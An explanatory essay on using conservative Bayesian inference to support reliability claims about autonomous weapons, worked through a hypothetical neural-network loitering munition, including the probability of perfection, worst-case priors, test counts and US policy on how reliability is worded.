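# Evidence for the prior in conservative Bayesian reliability claims about autonomous weapons

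## Why a reliability claim for an autonomous weapon needs a prior

A reliability claim about a weapon states how often the weapon will do the wrong thing and how confident the claimant is in that figure. Both are hard to supply for a weapon that picks its own targets. The errors that matter most ought to be very rare, and very rare errors seldom show up in tests, so even a clean test record leaves considerable uncertainty about how often they occur. Reliability engineers have met the same problem in nuclear plants and airliners, and one method they use is Bayesian inference, which combines the test results with a prior, the assessor's belief before the tests began. The assessor needs good grounds for that belief, because the result can't be trusted without them.

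### The weapon and its demands

A lethal autonomous function is the part of a weapon system that selects or engages a target without further human action. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09, similarly defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes two existing examples. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar transmitters from the early 1990s, and the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, reportedly uses AI to select and attack targets without any operator.

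A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. In a hypothetical example, a camera films the ground, and a neural network, a model trained on example images rather than programmed with explicit rules, scores each vehicle-like object for how closely it resembles an armoured vehicle. If the score passes a fixed threshold, the munition dives on the object. Ordinary software keeps the munition within a set area and time window. A soldier chooses the area and launches the weapon, but nobody confirms the target before it attacks.

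The munition is autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, even though the soldier has chosen to target any armoured vehicle in the area. Just Security finds the Pentagon's line between the two categories unclear in places, but the Department of Defense's glossary is explicit that the specific group an operator selects can be one particular formation of tanks but not a general class or type of target. Three senior officials must therefore approve the munition before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for urgent military need.

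A demand is one occasion on which the function must decide correctly. For the munition, that means one candidate object in front of the camera, such as a tank or a tractor. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the function fails on a randomly drawn demand. A failure can be either a false engagement, which is an attack on something the weapon must not attack, or a missed engagement, which is a failure to attack a valid target. Raising the threshold makes the munition attack fewer tractors but also miss more tanks. A munition that never attacked would commit no false engagements but would be useless. The Department of Defense rules this out in its definition of failure, under which minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission.

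An assessor therefore needs a separate probability of failure on demand (pfd) for each error. Bertolino and Strigini (1998) point out in *Assessing the risk due to software faults* that safety is reliability with respect to a different set of requirements, and that every formula still applies once the assessor has decided which failures count. For the munition, this section treats false engagements as the failures of interest.

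The pfd also depends on which objects the munition encounters. The operational profile describes how often each kind of demand occurs in use. Suppose the network mistakes a snow-covered tractor for an armoured vehicle once in 100 encounters, and any other object that it must not attack once in a million. In a mild November, when one candidate object in 1,000 is a snow-covered tractor, the pfd is about 1 in 90,000. In January, when the proportion is one in ten, the pfd is about 1 in 1,000, although the munition and its software are the same. A test campaign in November would therefore provide very little evidence about the pfd in January.

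The result of a statistical test holds only if the test inputs resemble operational use, and that is hard to judge. Bertolino and Strigini regard this as the main problem with statistical testing of any software. It is harder still for a weapon, because an enemy controls part of the operational profile. The Department of Defense lists decoys, spoofing and jamming among the causes of failure, and it expects weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries". An opponent who learns which inputs fool the network will present them more often.

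### What failure-free tests can show

If the pfd is p and demands are independent, the chance of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the developer wants to claim a pfd of at most 1 in 10,000. If the claim were false, the chance of n failure-free demands would be below 0.9999ⁿ. This bound falls to 5% when n reaches ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or 29,956. So about 30,000 failure-free demands, representative of actual use, give 95% confidence in the claim without a prior.

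Whether 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how often the army will use the weapon. If it buys 500 munitions and each one examines 20 candidate objects in its single flight, that makes 10,000 demands. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider a lifetime of the same length and calculate that being 90% sure of no failure requires a pfd of about 1 in 100,000.

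| Claimed upper limit on the pfd | Failure-free test demands for 95% confidence | Chance of no failure in 10,000 demands, if the pfd equals the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | below 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 99% |

After 30,000 test demands without a failure, the developer can support only a limit at which the fleet will more likely than not make at least one false engagement. Supporting the limit the army needs would take ten times as many tests, or about thirty test demands for every demand in service. Bertolino and Strigini identify this ratio of future use to past observation as the deciding factor. In their examples, a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system faces some 60 demands in 30 years, and a pfd of 1 in 1,000 gives it a 94% chance of handling them all without failure.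 An airliner type makes 3.6 million flights, and even a failure probability of 1 in 10 million per flight gives it only a 70% chance of completing them all without failure. The munition falls between these two cases, and testing it directly is possible in principle but very expensive.

The table also makes the developer's task look easier than it is, because it assumes that the tests produce no failures. A munition whose true pfd is exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 demands without a failure. One with a pfd ten times lower than claimed still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once. After a failure, the engineers will normally retrain the network or change the threshold. That produces a different function, so strictly the count of failure-free demands restarts from zero.

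The demands must also be independent, which increases the amount of testing needed. Thirty video frames of one truck are much closer to one demand than to thirty, and twenty trucks in one convoy share the same light, dust and camera angle. Bertolino and Strigini observe that software failures tend to depend on one another over short periods, while whole missions can usually be treated as independent. At twenty objects per flight, 30,000 demands would take 1,500 flights. If the network's errors on objects seen in the same flight tend to occur together, the number needed is somewhere between 1,500 and 30,000 flights. Simulated images cost far less, but before counting them the assessor has to establish that the network makes the same mistakes on simulated scenes as on real ones.

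### Chance in the world and uncertainty in the assessor

The claim "95% confidence in a pfd of at most 1 in 10,000" contains two different kinds of probability. For a given munition and operational profile, the pfd has a definite value, even if nobody knows it, and the army would observe it as a failure frequency if it could run millions of demands. The 95% describes how sure the assessor is that this value is at most 1 in 10,000. More evidence can reduce the assessor's uncertainty without changing how often the munition fails.

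The 95% in the testing calculation means that a munition worse than the limit would pass the test less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a munition that passed meets the limit, which also depends on how common bad munitions are among those of its kind. Bertolino and Strigini raise this objection to classical confidence levels for program correctness, which leave out how probable a faulty program was before testing. They consider such levels inadequate for deciding whether to accept a system.

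Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which is the assessor's probabilities for the possible values of the munition's probability of failure on demand (pfd) before the test results. To obtain the posterior, the probabilities after the results, the assessor multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the observed results under that value, then rescales so that the total is one. Suppose, for simplicity, that the pfd can only be 1 in 10,000 (good) or 1 in 1,000 (bad), and that the munition passes 3,000 demands without failure. A good munition would do so 74% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time. An assessor who began at even odds now gives the good value a probability of 94%, while one who began with 10% for the good value now gives it 62%. Both used the same test results and the same calculation, so the difference comes entirely from their priors.

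An assessor cannot avoid the problem by claiming to have no opinion. The usual way to express ignorance is to spread belief evenly over every pfd from 0 to 1. With that prior, it takes 29,955 failure-free demands to reach a posterior probability of 95% that the pfd is at most 1 in 10,000, which is almost exactly the classical answer. But someone who holds that prior expects the munition to fail on half of all demands and gives the developer's claim a prior probability of 1 in 10,000. Hardly anyone believes that of a weapon that has reached formal testing. The uniform prior is therefore a rather extreme opinion, and it accounts for much of the cost of the test campaign.

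A better-supported prior can greatly reduce the testing needed. Strigini and Povyakalo note that a 90% probability of having no relevant faults would by itself give a system at least a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 demands, or any other number. With conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor can start from a few justified statements about the prior instead of specifying it completely, and then take the worst result those statements allow.

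### How American policy words the demand

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers both a weapon's chance of failure and the assessor's confidence, but sets no numerical threshold for either. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions and is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Before development, reviewers must see test plans that will establish reliability "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". The directive also requires realistic developmental and operational trials, an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour, and further tests after changes. "Minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" appear only among the research priorities that one under secretary oversees.

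A revision of the directive is overdue, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year. The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", again without a number. The Xinhua correspondent 谭 (2026) reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that the government had published no new version by late September, so the 2023 text was still the public standard. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), an IANS article relaying the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats had removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" from a draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons earlier that month.

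### Where a prior could come from

Four kinds of evidence might support a prior for the munition. The first is service history, the record of a fielded system's successes and failures. The second is formal verification, a mathematical proof that software meets a written specification. The third is the development process, including the standards, reviews and checks the engineers worked under. The fourth is earlier versions of the same weapon, which help if the assessor has reason to think the new version is no worse.

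Strigini and Povyakalo distrust experts' direct estimates of the probability of failure on demand (pfd), although asking for them would be quicker. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcome, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A specialist in critical software has direct experience of relatively few products and never learns the true pfd of the reliable ones. Strigini and Povyakalo also do not accept inferring a failure rate from a list of good practices. Even if the practices remove faults, the number of faults left does not determine the pfd, because one fault may cause a failure on every demand and another on one in a billion. Bertolino and Strigini cite the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was built for very high reliability but went into service with a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission.

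The developer of the munition presumably believes in it already and has money and reputation at stake in its approval, so a justification for a prior has to persuade an independent assessor who starts out doubtful and loses nothing by saying no. That assessor needs to see each premise separately, with evidence open to inspection and a reason why the evidence supports a probability of, say, 90% rather than 50%. The assessor will also check that nobody has used the same evidence twice. If the engineers used 5,000 range trials to help set the attack threshold, or offer those trials as grounds for the prior, they cannot count them again among the 30,000 test demands.

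## How conservative Bayesian inference uses a partial prior

An assessor who requires evidence for every part of a prior can seldom complete it. Nobody can show from evidence how much more likely a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 20,000 is than one of 1 in 40,000. One or two statements about the munition may be easier to defend, such as a 50% chance that it will never make a false engagement, or 90% confidence that its pfd is at most 1 in 100,000. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses only such statements as its prior.

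The assessor writes down the statements and chooses the quantity the decision depends on, such as the probability that the fleet will complete 10,000 demands without a false engagement. Infinitely many priors agree with the statements. Updating each one with the test results gives a value for the chosen quantity, and the assessor reports the worst of these values. Mathematicians have proved for the common cases that the worst prior has a simple shape, so the assessor doesn't have to work through the priors one at a time.

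If the army would accept the munition at the reported value, it would also accept it under any other prior that fits the statements, so the rest of the prior does not affect the decision. Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the statements are the assessor's actual beliefs and the worst prior is only a cautious reading of them.

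A probability of perfection is an especially powerful statement. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, calls software perfect if it will never fail in a specific operating environment, so its pfd is exactly zero. Strigini and Povyakalo add that a claim of perfection stays valid when the frequencies of the demands change, as long as the range of demands and the required responses stay the same. For example, a munition that never mistook a snow-covered tractor for a tank would be just as safe in months when snow was more common.

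### Surviving m demands after n failure-free tests

Suppose the assessor gives perfection a probability P and says nothing about how bad the munition would be if it were imperfect. Suppose also, for the moment, that an imperfect munition can have only one pfd, q. If the munition has passed n independent tests, the probability R that it survives m further demands is

R = [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

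The denominator is the probability of passing the tests, and the numerator is the probability of passing the tests and then surviving in service. A perfect munition is certain to do both, so P appears unchanged in each.

Allowing only one non-zero pfd is the worst case because it gives the lowest probability of surviving service. Suppose P = 50% and the service life is as long as the test campaign, and consider two descriptions of an imperfect munition. In the first, it is equally likely to be a fairly good design that passes the tests 80% of the time or a poor one that passes 20% of the time. In the second, every imperfect munition passes 50% of the time. Both descriptions give an imperfect munition a 50% chance of passing the tests, but its chance of passing the tests and surviving service is the average of 0.8² and 0.2², or 34%, under the first and 0.5², or 25%, under the second. The first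 figure is higher because the tests remove most of the poor designs, so the munitions that pass are better on average than those that were tested. When all imperfect munitions have the same pfd, those that pass are no better than those that fail. Including the 50% chance of perfection, a munition that has passed the tests has an 89% probability of surviving service under the first description and 83% under the second.

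Strigini and Povyakalo prove the general result with Hölder's inequality. If an assessor replaces any spread of non-zero pfds with the single pfd that has the same chance of passing the n tests, the predicted survival probability falls or stays the same. The worst prior therefore puts all its probability on two values, zero and some q.

The remaining task is to find the worst q. If q is close to 1, an imperfect munition fails its first test, so a munition that passes is almost certainly perfect. If q is close to 0, even an imperfect munition will hardly ever fail in service. The worst value is in between, where an imperfect munition has a real chance of passing the tests and then failing in service.

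When m = n, ordinary algebra gives the answer. Write x for (1 − q)ⁿ, the chance that an imperfect munition passes the tests. The formula becomes

R = [P + (1 − P)x²] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Setting its derivative with respect to x to zero and simplifying gives

(1 − P)x² + 2Px − P = 0

The positive root is x = (√P − P)/(1 − P), which simplifies to √P/(1 + √P). At the minimum of a ratio, the ratio itself equals the derivative of its numerator divided by the derivative of its denominator. Here that is 2(1 − P)x/(1 − P), or 2x, so the worst-case survival probability is

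R = 2√P/(1 + √P)

With P = 0.9 and 10,000 tests, the worst-case q is about 1 in 14,000. A munition with that probability of failure on demand has a 49% chance of passing all the tests and the same chance of completing 10,000 demands in service without a failure.

When m and n differ, the minimum depends only on P and the ratio m/n, and a short numerical calculation will find it. The right-hand column below shows the formula's result for the fleet's 10,000 demands after the 30,000 failure-free tests discussed earlier.

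| Probability of perfection before testing | Worst-case chance of surviving as many demands as in the tests | Worst-case chance of surviving 10,000 demands after 30,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 50% | 83% | 92% |
| 10% | 48% | 73% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without a prior, the figure for the same tests was 37%. That figure measures something slightly different, but the comparison shows how much even a moderate belief in perfection adds. The last row contains zeros because an assessor who offers no belief at all has not excluded a prior with all its weight at a pfd close to 1, and test results cannot shift a prior that allows only one value.

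As m grows, the tests become less relevant and the worst case falls back towards P, the minimum that belief in perfection guarantees by itself. All these figures depend on the value of P and on the assumption that demands are independent, and the assessor has to justify both.

### Why a uniform prior is not cautious

An assessor might prefer to avoid the worst-case search by choosing a prior that seems harsh enough. Suppose the assessor gives perfection 50% and spreads the other 50% evenly over all pfds from 0 to 1, like the very pessimistic uniform prior described earlier. The average of (1 − q)ⁿ over all these values is 1/(n + 1), so after 1,000 failure-free tests the probability of surviving another 1,000 demands is

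[0.5 + 0.5/2,001] / [0.5 + 0.5/1,001] = 99.95%

The worst case for the same P is 83%, so the chance of at least one failure is 17%, more than 300 times the 0.05% in the other calculation. Both assessors gave perfection the same probability and saw the same tests, but they described an imperfect munition differently.

Strigini and Povyakalo call the caution of the uniform prior "deceptive". Under this prior, only about 0.2% of imperfect munitions have a pfd below 1 in 500, and the others would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 tests. Passing therefore raises the probability of perfection from 50% to 99.9%. Under the worst-case prior, every imperfect munition has a pfd of about 1 in 1,135 and a 41% chance of passing, so passing raises the probability of perfection only to 71%. An assessor using the uniform prior is more pessimistic before testing, giving the munition a 50% chance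 of passing compared with 71% under the worst-case prior, but is far more confident after it passes.

The effect remains when assessors agree on more. Salako and Muhammad took a uniform prior with no belief in perfection and kept only the probabilities it gives to three ranges of pfd, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. An assessor with the full uniform prior needs 4,602 failure-free tests to be 99% sure that the system will survive the next 46 demands, while an assessor who can defend only the three probabilities needs 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the shape of the uniform prior inside each range, for which nobody had offered evidence.

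Strigini and Povyakalo still recommend a detailed prior to anyone who has strong reasons for it, and they suggest using the worst-case calculation to see how much of the predicted reliability depends on those reasons.

### A confidence bound without perfection

For some systems, a claim of perfection isn't credible, and an assessor may be willing to say only that the pfd is at most some bound ε, with confidence θ. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) studied this starting point because of an argument they had met in practice. When British regulators were licensing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, experts could not agree that the evidence for its protection software supported a pfd of 1 in 10,000. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that, because people were fairly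 confident of 1 in 10,000, they could safely claim 1 in 1,000 and treat that as the true figure.

To see when such a step is valid, Bishop and colleagues looked for the worst possible mean pfd. The mean is the assessor's probability that the next demand will fail, allowing for uncertainty about the pfd itself. Before any tests, the worst prior puts probability θ on a pfd of exactly ε and the rest on a pfd of 1, so the worst mean is θε + (1 − θ). With 99% confidence in a bound of 1 in 2,000, that comes to about 1 in 95, nearly all of it from the 1% doubt about the bound. To claim a mean of 1 in 1,000 from a bound of 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in the bound.

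Lowering the claimed bound hardly reduces the worst-case mean pfd unless the assessor's confidence in the claim also rises. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a new system with a claimed pfd of 1 in a billion. If the assessor is 99% sure of the claim and thinks the pfd could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if the claim is wrong, the worst-case mean is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed figure.

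A few failure-free tests lower the worst-case mean pfd quickly, since a system that always fails cannot pass even one. In the 2011 example, the worst-case mean falls from 0.0105 to 0.000573 after 50 tests and to 0.000504 after 1,000. Even unlimited failure-free testing, which would rule out every pfd above the bound, could not bring it below the bound of 0.0005. This is because the assessor said only that the pfd is probably no higher than the bound, and a prior with all of that belief exactly at the bound fits the statement.

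The limit disappears if the assessor gives some probability to a pfd of exactly zero. The table rescales the results to expected failures in 10,000 demands. In every column the assessor is 99% confident that the pfd is at most 1 in 2,000, but the columns differ in how much of that 99% the assessor assigns to zero.

| Failure-free tests | Expected failures with no belief in perfection | With 10% for perfection | With 50% for perfection | With 90% for perfection |
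|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 104 | 102 | 100 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

An assessor could also push the limit down by stating a second, lower bound, but would then have to put a probability on an extremely small pfd, and experts are very poor at judging the extremes of a distribution. Bishop and colleagues think it is easier to believe that a program is perfect. An engineer can argue that a simple program with a simple design and some formal proof may be completely right. It is much harder to argue that a program too complex to be right will still fail less than once in a million demands, and that argument rests on different evidence.

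For some decisions the army may care less about the mean than about how sure it can be that a particular limit is met. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) start from the same kind of bound and calculate the lowest posterior confidence in a looser one. Their example is a driverless car whose makers aim for a fatality rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. Showing with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver takes 275 million fatality-free miles by the classical method. By the conservative Bayesian method, it takes 69 million if the assessor began 90% sure that the makers had met their goal, and 476 million if only 10% sure.

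The same formula applies to the munition. Suppose the developer wants 95% confidence in a pfd of at most 1 in 10,000. The classical method requires about 30,000 failure-free tests. An assessor who starts 90% sure that the pfd is at most 1 in 100,000 needs about 8,300, while one who starts 10% sure needs about 57,000. No number of tests could support a limit below 1 in 100,000 for either assessor, for the same reason that the worst mean could not fall below its bound.

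### Combining several statements

An assessor may be able to defend both a probability of perfection and a confidence bound. Salako and Muhammad solve the problem for any number of such statements. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and gives each a probability. In the worst prior, all of each interval's probability lies at a single point.

If the tests produced no failures, the position of these points follows a simple rule. There is one most damaging pfd, q*, and each interval's probability lies as close to q* as the interval allows. An interval below q* has its probability at its upper end, an interval above q* has it at its lower end, and the interval that contains q* has it at q* itself. The worst-case probability of surviving m demands after n tests is

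(1 − q*)ᵐ(n + m)/n

q* depends on the assessor's probabilities, and a computer solves for it by setting this expression equal to the survival probability under the worst prior. When m = n, the expression becomes 2(1 − q*)ⁿ, which is the 2x of the earlier derivation. Strigini and Povyakalo's result is the special case with some probability at zero and the rest in a single interval.

After 30,000 tests, a 50% prior probability of perfection gave the munition a worst-case chance of 92% of surviving 10,000 demands. If the assessor can also defend 90% confidence in a pfd of at most 1 in 100,000, the figure rises to 95%. With the confidence bound alone it is 89%, and unlimited testing would raise it only to about 90%. The assessor can keep adding statements as evidence comes in, and as the intervals narrow, the worst case approaches the answer from a complete prior.

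### A worst prior is worst for one quantity

The two-point prior gives the lowest probability of surviving m demands but not the lowest value of anything else, so Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using it to estimate other figures. In the example with P = 50% and 1,000 tests, the probability of perfection rose to 71%. An assessor who reported 71% as a cautious estimate would be wrong, because another prior that fits the same statement puts 50% on perfection and 50% on a pfd of one in a trillion. A munition with that pfd passes the tests practically as often as a perfect one, so the probability of perfection stays at 50%.

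*Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) shows how serious this is. Their assessor gives 50% to perfection, 49% to an imperfect system with a pfd below 1 in 1,000, and 1% to anything worse. After 100,000 failure-free tests, the worst-case probability of perfection is 50.5%. They suggest that, before seeing the test results, assessors should discard priors that no reasonable person would hold, such as one with a lump of probability at an arbitrary non-zero pfd. When they restricted the non-zero part of the prior to single-peaked curves from one standard family, the same tests gave 96%. But they chose that family only as an illustration, and an assessor who adopted it would be adding a belief that needs its own evidence.

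Using the wrong worst case can also make a system look worse than it is. Bishop and colleagues warn against subtracting the worst mean pfd from 1 and raising the result to the power m to get the probability of surviving m demands. With P = 50% and 1,000 tests, the worst mean is about 1 in 3,600, and this shortcut gives a 76% chance of surviving another 1,000 demands, while the correct worst case is 83%. Here the error is on the safe side, but it could lead the developer to run thousands of unnecessary tests.

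An assessor can address this caution by choosing the quantity first and repeating the search for the worst prior for each new quantity. Salako and Muhammad describe the method's conservatism as "relative, not absolute", because the worst prior changes with the observations, the statistical model and the claim. For the munition, the probability that the fleet completes its service life without a false engagement bears most directly on the army's decision, and the formula for surviving m demands gives this probability.

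### What one failure does to the argument

A perfect munition cannot make a false engagement, so a single false engagement reduces the probability of perfection to zero. If the assessor's only prior statement was about perfection, nothing then limits how bad the munition might be. A prior that puts all the weight not assigned to perfection near a pfd of 1 is still consistent with that statement, so the worst-case chance of survival is zero. This is true even if the failure came after 29,999 successes, when nobody would seriously think that the munition fails on almost every demand.

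Strigini and Povyakalo regard this fragility as an advantage, because it matches what engineers do. When a product with a reputation for being free of design faults fails, possibly because of its design, engineers normally take it out of service. They may find and fix the fault, which creates a new product with a new prior. Otherwise they have to show that the design did not cause the failure, or that the fault causes failures rarely enough to be acceptable. In each case they abandon the original argument. This seems right for a weapon that an army fielded on the grounds that it would probably never attack the wrong target, but it is less satisfactory for a system that everyone expected to fail occasionally.

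For such a system, the assessor needs more evidence from the start. Salako and Muhammad show that, after any failure, the worst case stays at zero unless the assessor has justified probabilities for at least three intervals of non-zero pfd, in addition to any probability of perfection. An assessor who gave the munition 50% for perfection and 90% for a pfd of at most 1 in 100,000 has only two such intervals, so one false engagement would reduce the worst case to zero.

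In their study of driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues avoid this collapse in confidence by assuming that the fatality rate cannot be below some tiny positive value, because tyres and engines fail even when the software is perfect. Confidence can then recover, but in one of their examples, supporting the claim despite one fatality takes 3.9 billion miles, sixteen times as many as the classical method requires.

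Recovery also depends on whether the records show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analyse a driverless car's safety monitor, which can intervene when it should not or fail to intervene when it should. The munition's false and missed engagements correspond to these two errors. Their assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor meets a very strict accuracy target. After nearly a trillion correct decisions, the assessor is 95% confident that it meets a slightly looser target, but the monitor then makes one error.

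If the log records an error but not its type, about ten billion further correct decisions restore the 95%. If the log records the type, and the assessor has assumed only that the two error rates cannot both be zero, no number of further correct decisions will restore it, because that assumption leaves open the possibility that an accurate monitor never makes the type of error just recorded. If the assessor can show that neither rate can be exactly zero, restoring the 95% takes about ten trillion correct decisions, a thousand times as many as when the log omits the type.

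The assessor with the less detailed log also used CBI and correctly found the worst case for the data in that log. The guarantee covers only the evidence and statistical model used in the calculation, so leaving out a relevant detail can make the result too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor who does not know the failure types calculate the worst case for every possible combination of types and report the lowest result. For the munition, it would be simpler for the test team to record whether each error was a false engagement or a missed one.

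## What perfection can mean when perception is learned

Most of the gain in the preceding calculations came from a prior probability of perfection. Reliability engineers developed that idea for small conventional programs, but the munition recognises its targets with a neural network. An assessor cannot assign the munition a probability of perfection until someone has defined what it would be perfect at.

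A claim of perfection, meaning a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of exactly zero, must state both a requirement and an environment. "Never attack a tractor" and "never attack outside the assigned area" are different requirements, and a munition could meet the second perfectly and the first poorly. The environment is the range of demands the claim covers. A munition that never mistakes a tractor for a tank on snowy farmland may still make that mistake in a desert.

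### Perfection, correctness and quasi-perfection

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, chose the word "perfection" over "correctness" because engineers judge correctness against detailed requirements, which are often wrong. A perfect system never suffers a critical failure, whatever its specification. Rushby (2013), in *Logic and Epistemology*, cites the software on an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London as an example of software that was correct but imperfect. Two engines stopped near the end of the flight, and the crew found some tanks critically low on fuel.

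The munition could fail in the same way. Suppose its specification is to attack any object that scores above 0.95. Software that attacks a tractor with a score of 0.97 meets that specification, but it is imperfect because the army's real requirement is that it not attack tractors.

Bishop and colleagues argued that perfection also differs from very high reliability because belief in it can rest on the simplicity of a design. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) give two meanings for a 90% probability of perfection, given that any one program is either perfect or not. It can express an assessor's belief, or it can be the share of perfect programs among all those that a development process might produce for the problem. A developer can sample from that population for a neural network by repeating the training,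 which usually starts from random weights and takes the images in random order, so each repetition produces a slightly different network. The developer could train a hundred networks this way but would learn only which ones had not failed yet, which doesn't establish that they are perfect.

Quasi-perfection is a pfd so close to zero that nobody expects a failure over the given exposure. Strigini and Povyakalo let an assessor put the favourable part of the prior at a small positive pfd instead of zero, because even a product with a long, clean record may contain a fault that has never caused a failure. Whether a pfd is small enough depends on the exposure. A pfd of 1 in a million is small enough for the fleet's 10,000 demands, but over a million demands it leaves only a 37% chance of no false engagement.

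### Why perfection is believable for some software

The case for perfection assumes that the function is simple, that someone can write down what it must do, and that analysis can cover everything it might do. Littlewood and Rushby's example is the Sizewell B reactor, whose main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought a claim of absolute correctness plausible for that system, so the requirement was a pfd no worse than 1 in 1,000. The backup system was hard-wired and did much less, and Littlewood and Rushby think it might have been possible to claim that it had no design faults.

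Bertolino and Strigini consider a probability of perfection above 90% plausible for a program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold and outputs a single bit, if the code has very few branches and engineers have checked it thoroughly. They add that even moderate trust in perfection is very hard to get for anything much more complicated.

The munition contains almost exactly this program, in the few lines that compare the network's score with the attack threshold. Those lines may well be perfect at comparing two numbers. Whether the munition attacks a tractor depends on the score, however, and for the network that produces it each premise fails:

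- **Simplicity.** Each operation in the network is elementary arithmetic, but there may be millions of learned weights, and no engineer designed what they compute together.
- **A written requirement.** Nobody can define an armoured vehicle in terms of pixels, so the developer supplies labelled pictures instead. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argue more generally that in an open environment nobody can define the desired behaviour for every possible set of conditions.
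- **Analysis.** A proof needs something to compare the network's output with. Without a definition of a tank, it can show only more limited properties, such as that small changes to one picture leave its classification unchanged.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, make the same distinction between two of their examples. They accept that a reactor protection system may have no faults, but they do not accept this possibility for driverless-car software, because it relies on imperfect machine learning to perform a complex task.

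Salako and Muhammad also rule out perfection for their safety monitor by assuming that its failure rate has a small positive floor. As evidence, they cite comparisons of pedestrian detectors in which errors persisted, including one of 16 leading detectors on six datasets. They acknowledge that such evidence makes a floor defensible but does not prove a physical limit, and they advise an assessor who doubts the floor to lower it, to zero if necessary.

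The benchmarks show that those detectors failed in varied street scenes, but a future detector might still be faultless in a narrower setting. However, an assessor who wants to give the munition a 50% probability of perfection needs positive reasons for that figure, and the lack of a proof that perfection is impossible isn't one.

### Splitting the network's error into three parts

A more promising proposal is to claim perfection for only part of the network's error. It comes from Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, research that the UK Ministry of Defence part-funded through its laboratory Dstl. They start from the network's generalisation error, the proportion of inputs it misclassifies when each input counts according to its frequency in use. If every misclassification counts as a failure, this is the same quantity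 as the pfd. They then divide it into three parts:

- The **estimation error** is the gap between the trained network and the best network with the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers and connections. Better training reduces it.
- The **approximation error** is the gap between that best network and the best classifier of any kind. A better architecture reduces it.
- The **Bayes error** is the error rate of the best possible classifier, and no work on the network can reduce it.

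Suppose the munition's network misclassifies 30 objects in 10,000, the best network of its architecture would misclassify 20, and the best conceivable classifier would misclassify 5. The estimation error is then 10 in 10,000, the approximation error is 15, and the Bayes error is 5.

Zhao and colleagues propose that developers of safety-critical networks should aim to reduce the estimation and approximation errors to zero, and that a network can be "possibly perfect" in this restricted sense. An assessor who is 90% confident that the developers succeeded puts 90% of the prior probability at the Bayes error, ε, rather than at zero, as in a conventional claim of perfection.

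The proposal has a gap in its definitions. Zhao and colleagues measure error against a function that gives every input one true label. That function would be a classifier that never errs, so the Bayes error would be zero. The Bayes error can be positive only if the same image sometimes comes from different kinds of object, as when a camouflage net hides whether the vehicle underneath is a tank or a tractor. Allowing for such images suits the munition well enough, but it gives the Bayes error a different meaning from their own example, in which two people label one picture differently, because the type of vehicle under a net doesn't depend on what the labellers think.

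The support for the 90% is also weak. The cited research proves that a standard training method can find globally optimal networks, but only in terms of error on the training images. A network can classify every training image correctly and still fail on new ones. The claim that a network matches the best possible classifier on every image the munition will encounter is nearly as strong as a claim of ordinary perfection, and the same three premises count against it.

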